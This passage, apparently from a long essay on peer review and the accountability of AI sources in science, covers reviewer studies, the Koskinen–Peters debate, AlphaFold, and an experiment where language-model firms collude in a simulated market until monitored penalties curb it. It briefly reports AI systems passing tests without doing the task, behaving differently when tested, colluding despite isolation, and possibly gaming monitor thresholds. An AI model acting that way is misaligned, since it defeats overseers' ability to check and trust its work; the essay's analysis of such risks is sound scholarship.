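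In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger trial with 607 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, either in a workshop or from a take-home package. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and the training had only a small effect. The error reviewers noticed most often was biased assignment of patients to treatments, which is among the most serious errors a clinical trial can have. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

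Both trials tested readers one at a time, whereas journals usually consult two or three. If each reader independently finds 29% of the errors, three readers together find 64% (1 − 0.71³). But some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of noticing half of the errors and a 7% chance of noticing the other half. The average reader still finds about 29%, but three readers together would find 88% of the easy errors and only 20% of the hard ones. Extra reviewers therefore help least with the errors that people are not used to looking for.

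Who the extra reader is seems to matter more. In 2016, Rachel Bruce and colleagues pooled randomised trials of ways to improve peer review. Training reviewers did not improve their reports, and checklists did not improve the final papers, but adding a statistician to the reviewers did. In a 2025 trial at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an AI system gave human reviewers feedback on randomly chosen reviews. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that raters judged the reviews revised in response to be better, without knowing which ones they were. The raters assessed the reviews, so the trial does not show that reviewers missed fewer errors in the papers.

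In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon, working for *Science*, tested the whole editorial process with a fake study of a lichen substance that supposedly slowed the growth of cancer cells. It contained flaws that any competent reviewer should have spotted, such as a graph that contradicted its caption. He sent versions of it under invented names to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors. Of these, 157 accepted it, 98 rejected it, and the rest had not decided or seemed to be defunct. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

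Most of the journals that reached a decision on the hoax paper showed no sign of having reviewed it, though people often cite the hoax as proof that peer review fails. Bohannon also included many publishers that a librarian had listed as suspected predators, which take authors' money and do little in return. He sent nothing to subscription journals, so he could not say whether they would have done better. But he did show that a reader who knows only that a paper appeared in a "peer-reviewed journal" cannot assume that anyone reviewed it.

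Reviewers do even worse with fraud, because a manuscript seldom contains the evidence that would expose it. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) quote a criminologist who observed that reading a paper "is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". They cite investigations that found no unusual negligence by the reviewers or editors who had passed well-known frauds. They also cite surveys in which reviewers admit that they are reluctant to accuse anyone even when they are suspicious.

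### Whether reviewers agree, and what sways them

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published an experiment in which they resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. Each article came from a different journal and was by researchers at prestigious departments, whose names and institutions Peters and Ceci replaced with invented ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in method.

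These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, or roughly seven in every nine, so the published articles did about as well as typical submissions. Nine papers are too few for a firm conclusion. Peters and Ceci also did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so their result could mean that reviewers decide almost at random, that they favour famous institutions, or both.

Later studies separated the two explanations. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues that found an average kappa of about 0.17 for journal manuscripts. Heesen and Bright take such figures as evidence that reviewers are not detecting quality, since people who detect the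 same thing should agree about it.

But low agreement is compatible with a fair amount of skill. Suppose half of all submissions deserve publication, and each reviewer judges correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other. Then kappa equals (2*p* − 1)². A kappa of 0.17 would mean that each reviewer is right about 71% of the time. This is the best case, because shared prejudice also produces agreement. Two reviewers who both like papers with large effects may agree without either being a good judge.

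The organisers of NeurIPS, the conference where GPTZero found the invented citations, tested the consistency of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2014 one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other had accepted, and in 2021 the figure was 50.6%.

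The two NeurIPS committees did considerably better than chance, though their disagreement is still alarming for an author who needs a paper there to get a job. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so if they had drawn lots, one would have rejected more than three-quarters of the other's choices. They agreed much more about which papers to reject. On these figures, a paper that one committee rejected had only about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

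Defenders reply that committees disagree mostly about borderline papers. This is plausible, because random error in scores can tip a borderline paper either way but will rarely rescue a terrible one. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, found some support for this in a follow-up seven years later. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores had gone on to collect more citations, but among accepted papers, scores and citations were unrelated. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process had identified poor papers well but not good ones. This suggests that review is more useful for excluding weak work than for ranking the rest. It does not show that the committees could tell correct papers from incorrect ones, because citations measure influence better than truth.

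Prestige is easier to test, because researchers can keep the paper constant and change which author's name reviewers see. Jürgen Huber and colleagues did this in 2022 with a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it, and over 500 did. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only his colleague's. The study used a single paper in one field, but the effect is very large.

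Andrew Tomkins and colleagues found smaller effects at a computer science conference in 2017, where two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors at top universities, and 2.10 for authors at top companies. If a paper had a 25% chance with a reviewer who could not see the names, seeing them would raise the chance to 35% for a famous author and 41% for an author at a top company. This violates Merton's norm of universalism. A famous developer's name on an AI-written paper could easily have the same effect.

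### Whether review improves papers or deters bad ones

Reviewers also ask authors to make changes, so a journal that chooses badly among papers might still improve the ones it prints. Tom Jefferson and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a 2007 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. They found only 28 relevant studies of editorial peer review, and concluded that there was little evidence that it ensures the quality of biomedical research. They added that this does not prove peer review fails, since the studies were few and the effects are hard to measure.

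There is some direct evidence that papers get better. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* before and after review and editing. Assessors scored the manuscripts on 34 aspects without knowing which version they were reading, and 33 of these improved. The average gain was 0.23 points on a five-point scale, with the clearest improvements in how authors discussed the limits of their studies and how strongly they worded their conclusions. In 2020 Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues compared biomedical preprints, which authors post online before review, with the published versions. The published versions reported about five percentage points more of the information readers need to assess a study.

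Peer review does improve manuscripts, but the known improvements are small and mostly concern how authors report their work. For example, readers benefit from learning that a study left out patients over eighty, but its analysis may be just as flawed as it was before review.

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge whether individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, important, and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure of all three, the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Reviewers also noticed largely different problems, with a second human reviewer raising only about a quarter of the first's points. This makes low agreement look less worrying, because an editor learns more from three people who each notice different problems than from three who notice the same one.

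Review's main benefit might also come before anyone submits a paper. If authors expect experts to read their manuscript, they may check it more carefully, or decide not to submit something they know is bad. Experiments with planted errors can't detect this effect, because they only cover the papers that reviewers see. Heesen and Bright doubt that the effect is strong. They call peer review a "paper tiger" and argue that people tempted to commit fraud would soon learn how rarely reviewers catch it.

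They do, however, cite work by the economist Erin Hengel suggesting that women spend more time than men polishing their prose during review, presumably because they expect harsher criticism. If that explanation is right, authors do respond to expected scrutiny. But clearer prose doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, and nobody seems to have measured how much bad research the prospect of review prevents.

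### Publishing first and reviewing afterwards

Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ* and one of Schroter's co-authors, wrote in 2006 that there was little evidence that peer review was effective and a great deal of evidence of its defects. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni went further in a 2022 essay, calling universal peer review a failed experiment. He has also argued that scientific progress depends on the best work, so a filter that removes the worst does little good, and may do harm if it delays or rejects something original.

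The philosophers Heesen and Bright turned such complaints into a systematic argument. They propose that scientists publish papers online when they consider them ready, then post new versions in response to comments. Journals would choose among papers that are already public, using peer review if they like. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this: researchers read papers on the preprint server arXiv and treat journal publication as an afterthought.

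Their standard is how efficiently the scientific community produces knowledge. They go through the likely effects of the change and ask of each whether it would be better, worse or about the same as the present system:

| Verdict | Effects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Speed, use of scientists' time, barriers for women, library costs, careers, power of editors | Scientists share results at once, and recognition depends more on how the whole field responds |
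| About the same | Sorting good papers from bad, detecting fraud, following fashions | Reviewers do the first two badly, and scientists would still want to please their peers |
| Unknown | A guarantee for outsiders, extra attention for famous authors | Nobody has good evidence either way |

If no effect in the table favours the present system, we don't need to decide how much each one matters. The argument also puts the burden of proof on peer review, which is reasonable given how much time it takes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers spent well over 100 million hours on it in 2020.

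But the argument depends on the claim that the change would make no difference to sorting, and the NeurIPS experiments are evidence against this. The committees agreed much more often than chance would predict, and later citations partly justified their rejections, so they were doing at least some sorting. If abolishing their work would lose something, one has to weigh that loss against the time saved. Heesen and Bright also treat a lack of evidence as a reason to leave an effect out of the comparison, although they admit that this makes their conclusion quite uncertain.

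The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom objects in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* that Heesen and Bright ignore the cost of changing the system and the ways review before publication may avoid bias. Huber's experiment shows why the second objection matters. An editor can hide the author's name from reviewers before a paper is public, but this becomes much harder once anyone can look up the paper. Open publication could therefore increase the advantage of famous authors, which is one of the two effects that Heesen and Bright could not settle.

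### Many readers instead of three

In a later paper, *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) argue that open review would sort papers better than journal review does, not just equally well. They apply Condorcet's theorem on majority votes to peer review. They argue that if reviewers cannot judge quality better than chance, journals might as well choose papers at random, and if reviewers can, a larger group will usually judge better than three would.

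Arvan and colleagues illustrate this with judges who are right only 51% of the time. A hundred such judges often reach the wrong verdict, but with 100,000 the chance of a wrong verdict is around one in ten billion. Arvan and colleagues concede that no paper will get 100,000 reviews. But if each reviewer is right about 70% of the time, which a kappa of 0.17 would allow, using eleven reviewers instead of three already makes the verdict much more reliable.

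Open review would waste fewer reviews, so getting eleven for each paper may take less extra work than it sounds. Suppose two journals reject a paper before a third accepts it, and each asks two reviewers. Six people have assessed the paper, but the third journal's editors see only the last two reports, and readers usually see none. If every review were public, all six would count. Authors revise their papers between submissions, so some older reviews would no longer apply. Arvan and colleagues suggest attaching each review to the version the reviewer read.

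They offer two preprints that attracted intense discussion as examples. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, proposed a theory of everything, and public discussion soon led physicists to agree that it was flawed. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted around 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians spent years studying the proof and published a description of what they considered a serious gap, but a journal accepted the work in 2020.

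But both papers made sensational claims, unlike most papers. Volunteers choose what to read, so a few papers might get hundreds of reviews and many would get none. A journal editor at least keeps asking until somebody agrees to review. Arvan and colleagues admit they have only anecdotes about how widely physicists and mathematicians discuss new preprints. They hope academics will come to see public reviewing as a duty, as many now see reviewing for journals.

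Arvan and colleagues' dilemma also leaves out the possibility that invited specialists are right about a paper more often than not while a larger group of volunteers is not, especially when the paper's mistake is one that most people in the field would make. Adding readers would then make the verdict worse. Reviewers who can see earlier reviews may also follow them. Arvan and colleagues recognise this second problem and discuss ways to keep judgements independent. They would also consider recording the verdicts of a core group of experts separately.

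The proposals matter most for readers outside the field, whose interests Heesen and Bright leave as an open question. A scientist can ignore bad papers and build on good ones, which is why Mastroianni cares more about the best work than the worst. The woman whose father has Parkinson's is relying on a single paper, and if it is a bad one, the good ones will not help her. She needs a filter more than a neurologist does, but is less able to judge one. If she finds the paper in a journal today, she learns at most that a few people read and recommended it. With open review she could see how many experts had assessed the paper, what they objected to and whether the author had answered, but she would have to recognise which reviewers were experts.

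## The case that AI sources cannot be held to account

Science and the courts both assume that somebody is responsible for a claim. If the claim proves false, others can find that person, ask for an explanation and penalize them. None of this may be possible with an AI source. Readers may not know which system produced a claim, the system may give a false account of how it reached it, and it has no money, job or reputation to lose. People who take this position accept that institutions make science reliable, but they think institutions do so largely by holding people to account. They therefore expect the same rules to achieve much less when the source is a machine.

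### Relying on things and trusting people

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by arguing that people can betray our trust, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. If a climber's rope snaps, she has misjudged it, but if her partner lets go of the rope to answer his phone, he has wronged her. On Baier's account, it makes no sense to trust anything that cannot answer for what it does. Other philosophers use "trust" more loosely, for any well-founded expectation that something will work, which would include trust in a rope or a chatbot. The choice of word matters less than whether science can do without the kind of trust that people can betray.

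One of Hardwig's examples in 1985 was a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of charm particles. Some of the team had improved the accelerator, others had collected the data, and five separate groups had analysed 2.5 million photographs. Nobody could have done the whole experiment alone, and many of the team would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If each of them knew the result, they knew it partly by taking the others' word.

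Early modern scientists were open about whose word they took. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin argues that experimenters in seventeenth-century England borrowed their rules of belief from the way gentlemen treated one another. A gentleman had his own income, so nobody could easily pay or order him to lie, and anyone who called him a liar risked a duel. Servants, tradesmen and most women counted as less credible because they depended on others. Robert Boyle, a rich earl's son who became famous for his air-pump experiments, was well placed to be believed when he reported strange results to people who would never see them.

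Boyle's assistants worked the pump and recorded many of the observations, but his reports seldom name them, and he vouched for their work himself. Under several proposals for AI, a machine would similarly do the research and a person of some standing would answer for it. However, Boyle could stand next to his assistants and ask them what they had seen, and a person answering for a machine may not be able to check its work that way.

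The historian Barbara Shapiro has objected that Shapin makes too much of rank. She argues that experimenters learned from English courts, which also considered how many witnesses agreed and whether they had been in a position to see. Rank was a poor guide to truth anyway, since the assistants often knew the apparatus best. Huber's experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed that reviewers still give some weight to an author's rank.

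### Koskinen's argument

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen applied these ideas to AI. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Scientists work together and depend on contributions from colleagues that they cannot check themselves.
2. They can only manage this dependence if they trust one another, in the sense of trust that people can betray.
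3. Only someone who can answer for their work is a suitable object of such trust.
4. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand, as long as somebody else understands it and answers for it.
5. Nobody can fully understand how some AI systems reach their results, so nobody can fully answer for them.
6. Scientists use these systems anyway, so the accepted account of how science produces knowledge does not cover AI-based science.

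Like Hardwig, Koskinen thinks that checks can reduce scientists' need for trust but cannot remove it. The trust she refers to in the second step is therefore not blind.

The fourth step explains why microscopes and telescopes never caused this problem. A biologist who could not build a microscope trusts the people who can, just as people crossing a bridge trust the engineers who built it.

For the fifth step, Koskinen uses an idea the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the limits of human nature make it impossible for that person to know everything relevant to whether its result is right. A biologist could in principle learn optics, but no amount of study would let her follow the billions of calculations a large neural network performs to label an image.

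Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they put it next to an object, image-recognition systems classified the image as a toaster, whatever the object was. It was not entirely clear why this worked. Any scientist would notice if a system mistook a seagull for a toaster, but an equally serious error that looked plausible might go unnoticed.

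She is also concerned about choices that involve values. Suppose a neural network sorts the Parkinson's patients into those whose disease is progressing and those who are stable. Some patients will be borderline. If the network tends to call them stable, researchers will miss some harm, and if it tends to call them progressing, researchers will raise some false alarms. A doctor who sorted the patients could say what cutoff she used and why, but nobody chose the network's cutoff.

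Koskinen has no objection when an opaque system only suggests a hypothesis and researchers then test it by other means, but she argues that philosophers lack an account of the remaining cases. She does not claim that AI-based science is unreliable or that scientists should stop doing it.

Koskinen rejects two accounts of how scientists can rely on AI they do not understand. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque process if tests, past success and expert knowledge show that it consistently gives good results. Koskinen agrees that scientists reason like this, but says the account leaves out responsibility. Andy Clark treats a person and a tool as a single thinker, who can rely on the tool as people rely on their own memory, without understanding how it works. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept memory unchecked either, and that historians test recollections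 against other evidence.

In *Science Without Trust* (2025), the philosopher of science Edouard Machery disputes the second step instead. He points out that even the best baseball hitters miss more often than they hit. A manager who puts one in the team assumes only that he can hit the ball and will try. A lost hiker who gets directions from an unsure stranger will follow them but ask again when she meets someone else. Machery argues that scientists could treat their colleagues the same way and suspend judgement on whether a given report is sound. He quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a young colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later found that the colleague had made the data up. She could have kept checking the data while still working with him.

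If Machery is right, science needs less trust than Hardwig and Koskinen suppose. But his weaker attitude still assumes that the source is trying to give well-founded reports. That assumption is fair for most colleagues, even those who act only out of self-interest, but less safe for a system that may have learned to pass tests without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's hacking exercises. Asking a second source also helps less if it is a copy of the first.

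### Peters's replies

Peters (2024) offers several replies to Koskinen in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*. One is that scientists often use simple statistical models that anyone with training can follow, and that these frequently do as well as neural networks. This is a fair point about much of data analysis, but it doesn't apply to systems that write papers, since no transparent model can write a paper.

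Peters's main reply is that Koskinen's argument needs a strict meaning of taking responsibility, one that requires a full understanding of how a system works inside. Peters argues that nobody uses this meaning elsewhere. Taking responsibility might instead require only the ability to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. For example, a parent doesn't understand everything that goes on in a three-year-old's brain, but will commonly have to pay if the child damages a neighbour's property.

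If people could answer only for what they fully understood, scientists could not answer for their own conclusions. They are not aware of everything that influences their judgements, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Peters thinks that science developed training in methods, reporting rules and replication because human minds are opaque, and that developers can build similar checks around AI. He also fears that Koskinen's view would let companies deny responsibility for a system on the grounds that nobody understands it.

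Koskinen answered in May 2024. In the passages that Peters quotes in his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, she says that trustworthy researchers must be able to describe on request how they classified their data and by what criteria. In her view, scientists can publish everything that others need to evaluate a conclusion, even if they cannot describe their own brains, but software that tries to explain an AI system's output afterwards does not provide this. She regards developers as morally and sometimes legally responsible for making tools for which they cannot take informed responsibility as knowers.

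Peters then asks what "everything that others need" includes. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan might point to the relevant region of the brain, mention her training on thousands of scans, and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Developers can offer much the same for an AI system. Some programs estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a result. Researchers can test the estimate by covering the part it highlights and seeing whether the result changes. Peters concedes that none of these methods is foolproof. He suggests treating trust as a matter of degree, with research that uses opaque AI perhaps deserving somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

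Peters seems right that full transparency cannot be the standard. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, defines opacity more practically as being unable to trace the steps of a process before someone has to make a decision. Opacity then becomes a trade-off between the benefit of a result and the effort of monitoring how it was produced, and this applies to people as well as machines.

But Peters's comparison between people and machines is limited because, as he admits, a researcher can bring her future conduct into line with the reasons she has given, while current explanation software cannot do this for the system it describes. If the neuroradiologist says that she ignores a patient's age, her colleagues can hold her to it next week. Peters replies that developers can adjust the system instead. They can, but they may work in another country and never hear about the case.

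### Testing in place of trust

The best-known counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The shape largely determines what a protein does, and working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. Nobody can follow how AlphaFold2 arrives at a prediction, but biologists worldwide use its results. Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of opaque oracles* that they can use them because researchers have shown by experiment that AlphaFold2 is reliable for this purpose.

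The evidence comes from a contest that structural biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published, so the teams cannot look up the answers. Independent assessors compare the teams' predictions with the laboratory results, and they do not need to know how any program works. In 2020 AlphaFold2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, and the organisers treat a score of around 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

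According to Ortmann, scientists have to trust the researchers who tested AlphaFold2 rather than its makers, and they don't have to trust that anyone understands it. This counters Koskinen's fifth step, because the testers can answer fully for their tests even though nobody can answer fully for the network.

Other philosophers doubt that testing fully explains why scientists can rely on AI predictions. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2025) notes that scientists have not individually tested most of AlphaFold's predictions and never will, because there are more than 200 million of them. She argues that the predictions can still count as scientific knowledge if the scientific community properly integrates them into its work. Song (2026) likewise holds that AlphaFold's reliability depends on how its predictions connect with other scientific products and communities, not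 only on whether they match the proteins.

These accounts are compatible. A biologist who designs a drug around a predicted shape will soon find out if the shape is badly wrong, because the drug won't bind. AlphaFold2 also attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, which shows users where to be careful. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog sceptical of such systems, cites a survey in which only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. If that figure is right, it fits quite well with Machery's picture of biologists who use the predictions constantly and keep checking them.

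### Claims that no contest covers

AlphaFold2 answers one kind of question, and laboratories can determine the right answer for a sample of cases. An AI agent that writes research papers makes many kinds of claims, most of which have no known answer to check them against. The agent behind the Parkinson's paper might be excellent at heart disease and poor at anything involving frail patients. Its average accuracy across all its papers would not reveal this, and an average across its Parkinson's papers would rest on very few cases.

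Researchers could still get closer to Ortmann's standard. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomised drug trials by analysing insurance records. The results agreed well when the records let them copy a trial's design closely, and much less well otherwise. Researchers could give an AI agent the same 32 tasks before using it on new questions, to see how often its methods mislead when a trial has already given the answer. However, the agent might recognise the published trials, or behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. AlphaFold2 doesn't raise this worry because it only predicts protein shapes.

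In another respect, systems that write are easier to check than the image classifiers Koskinen had in mind. A classifier gives only a label. An agent that analyses hospital records writes a program to do it, and anyone with access to the program and the data can see which patients were left out and how progression was defined. By Koskinen's reasoning, it then matters little how the agent thought of the analysis, because the justification is public. The problem returns if the agent itself reads doctors' notes on 30,000 patients and decides who got worse, because the crucial step is then inside the network again.

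That leaves the agent's reports about its own conduct, such as a statement that it confirmed the result on a separate group of patients. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that most philosophers count a statement as testimony only if the speaker intends to communicate something, and he assumes that current AI systems have no intentions. He recommends reasoning about them *as if* they were human witnesses, while tracking where the comparison fails. One important difference is that a human witness who lies risks punishment.

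So Koskinen's conclusion looks too strong for AI systems that researchers have tested thoroughly on one kind of task, and for work whose justification they can publish in full. It is more convincing for claims that depend on the source's honesty. Readers have some reason to expect honesty from a human source, even if they know nothing about the person's character, because a dishonest person risks exposure. They have the same reason to expect it from an AI source only if penalties can influence what the AI does.

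### Whether agents respond to penalties

A researcher who loses her post for fraud cannot easily return to research under another identity. If a journal bans an AI agent, however, the operator can start another copy of the same model under a new name within minutes. The new agent tends to behave the same way but has a clean record. It has no information about the ban unless somebody includes it in its instructions.

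A track record can still help readers choose between sources, even if it does not deter misconduct. When an agent invents data, readers learn something about every agent that runs on the same model, whereas a researcher who does so reveals little about her colleagues. But the record applies only to that version of the model, and developers replace their models every few months.

Economists often describe deterrence with a simple condition. A penalty deters someone who cares only about gains and losses if

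p × S ≥ G,

where *p* is the probability that breaking the rule leads to punishment, *S* is the loss that the punishment causes, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. If an agent can abandon its identity at no cost, *S* is close to zero and even perfect detection will not deter it. Cryptographic credentials of the kind that Marchal and colleagues propose would at least make it harder for an agent to escape a penalty by changing its name.

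Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested how penalties affect agents that cannot escape them. They used a simulated Cournot market, in which firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could sell the same two products. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that such firms tend to divide the market without communicating. Each firm comes to produce almost only one of the products and so faces little competition for it, at customers' expense.

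The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms tried to make as much profit as they could. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs that they were dividing the market, and published rules determined the consequences. A firm first received a warning, then paid fines that rose from 35% to 100% of its profit in the round. Persistent offenders had to leave the market for a few rounds. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

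GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the market with one in which each firm responds as profitably as it can to the other's output.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
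| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made almost no difference to collusion on average. With it, Grok-4 Fast colluded less (its score fell from 3.20 to 2.40), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (2.93 to 3.60). Penalties reduced the collusion score in all six pairings of models. This effect did not come from the threat alone, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or punishment, and the program issued 427 fines in total.

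This is good evidence against the simple view that nobody can sanction an AI system. As far as anyone knows, the agents had no careers or feelings to protect, but they were instructed to maximise a number, and the fines reduced it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build a general theory on this idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that developers cannot rely on training or written rules to make agents behave, and should arrange the agents' surroundings so that following the rules is their best option.

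The monitoring program and the collusion score both measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, so agents that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would have improved their scores even if they had found another way to exploit customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The agents in the third condition also received a notice every round with their status and how to recover it, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines rather than the reminders.

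The experiment also made enforcement unusually easy. The firms kept their identities and notes from round to round, and could not leave and return under another identity. Every firm's output was public, so a simple program could detect an offence almost at once, which made *p* in the formula high. Nobody has a program that can detect false scientific claims as reliably, and the agent that wrote the Parkinson's paper could be gone before a trial contradicts it. Monitoring can also miss behaviour its designers never thought to look for, such as the coordination among OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents that METR, which evaluates AI systems, described in August 2026.

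### Making the operator answer

If penalties on the agent are unreliable, an institution can penalise whoever runs it, as Törnberg proposes. An operator has money and a reputation, and cannot copy itself or start again under a new name as easily as an agent can. Peters's example of the parent works the same way. Koskinen accepts this much, agreeing that developers can bear moral and legal responsibility for systems they do not understand.

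Some institutions already hold people and companies responsible for what their AI tools produce. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, decided in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, and that the human authors are responsible for everything the tool contributes. That year, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about refunds from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

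But making somebody responsible is not enough to deter carelessness. Journals have held authors responsible for their references all along, yet invented references in published papers have become far more common since 2023. Suppose an operator saves 200 euros per paper by skipping its checks, and readers expose one unchecked paper in a hundred. By the deterrence formula, each exposure would have to cost the operator at least 20,000 euros to make checking worthwhile. An operator who publishes from abroad under an invented company name can ignore a penalty of any size.

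It can also be hard to decide who the operator is. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a hospital may have supplied the data and asked the question. If forty agents from different operators each contributed a small step to the Parkinson's paper, a false result may not be any one operator's fault. Too much liability could also do harm, because a hospital that fears lawsuits may not publish, or may keep quiet about its use of AI. A more modest rule would hold the operator liable for failing to run specified checks and keep records, whether or not the result is true. Investigators could establish whether the operator had done so soon after publication, without waiting for a trial.

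Liability of this kind restores the operator's motive for care, which is a large part of what the sceptics say is missing, but it doesn't give the operator any new knowledge. The company behind the Parkinson's agent may be prepared to pay compensation and still not know whether the drug works. Its motive will improve the science only if there are tests it can run.

### Institutions that need people

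Making operators liable also assumes that courts, journals and governments will keep acting for the people who depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) questions whether they would if AI systems took over most of the work. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people in order to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so its rulers have a reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content, and the population has some power to resist. If machines could fill these roles, the state would lose much of that reason, even if no machine ever deceived anyone.

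The argument also applies to scientific institutions. A journal that treats its contributors badly may lose its reviewers, and a laboratory that fakes results has to hide this from its own staff. Three junior researchers exposed the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel in 2011 after becoming suspicious of his data. A laboratory staffed by AI agents may have nobody who would become suspicious, or who could resign and tell a newspaper. Developers might train agents to report misconduct, but the operator responsible for it would probably also control the agents' instructions.

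*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a prediction about whole societies, and there is little direct evidence for it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A simple version of the argument also has historical counterexamples, since slave-owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved but did not serve their interests. Dependence protects people only if they can withhold their work and go elsewhere. Scientists can do this today, since a reviewer who dislikes a journal can refuse its next request. Readers such as the woman whose father has Parkinson's contribute no work to the journal, so they have always depended on others to refuse on their behalf.

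## The case for checking the claim and not the claimant

Penalties and liability matter most when readers cannot test what a source tells them. People who take the fourth position would rather test the claim, since a calculation, for example, is right or wrong whoever did it. They think institutions should put less effort into deciding which sources to believe and more into building good tests.

The Royal Society of London adopted the motto *nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it", in the 1660s. The phrase comes from the Roman poet Horace, who wrote that he was not bound to swear by the words of any master. The Society's members wanted to settle questions by experiment rather than by citing ancient authorities. In practice, most of them took Robert Boyle's word for the results of his air-pump experiments, because very few people owned an air pump. How far anyone can follow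 the motto depends on the money and equipment needed to test a claim.

### Claims that are easier to check than to find

Suppose an AI source states that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. Finding the factors takes longer, since someone who tries the prime numbers in order will fail 23 times before reaching 89. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, a computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

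Multiplying the proposed factors of a number shows whether they are correct, even if the source is dishonest, guessed them, or copied them from someone else. A source that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is still useful here, because the user can discard the wrong answers with almost no effort. This makes the approach attractive for AI systems, which produce many candidate answers quickly and are often wrong.

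The Parkinson's claim, by contrast, would take years to test in a trial, though an agent can write the paper in an afternoon. Most claims fall between these two, and the case for ignoring the source gets weaker as the test takes more time and money or becomes less complete.

### What a proof assistant verifies

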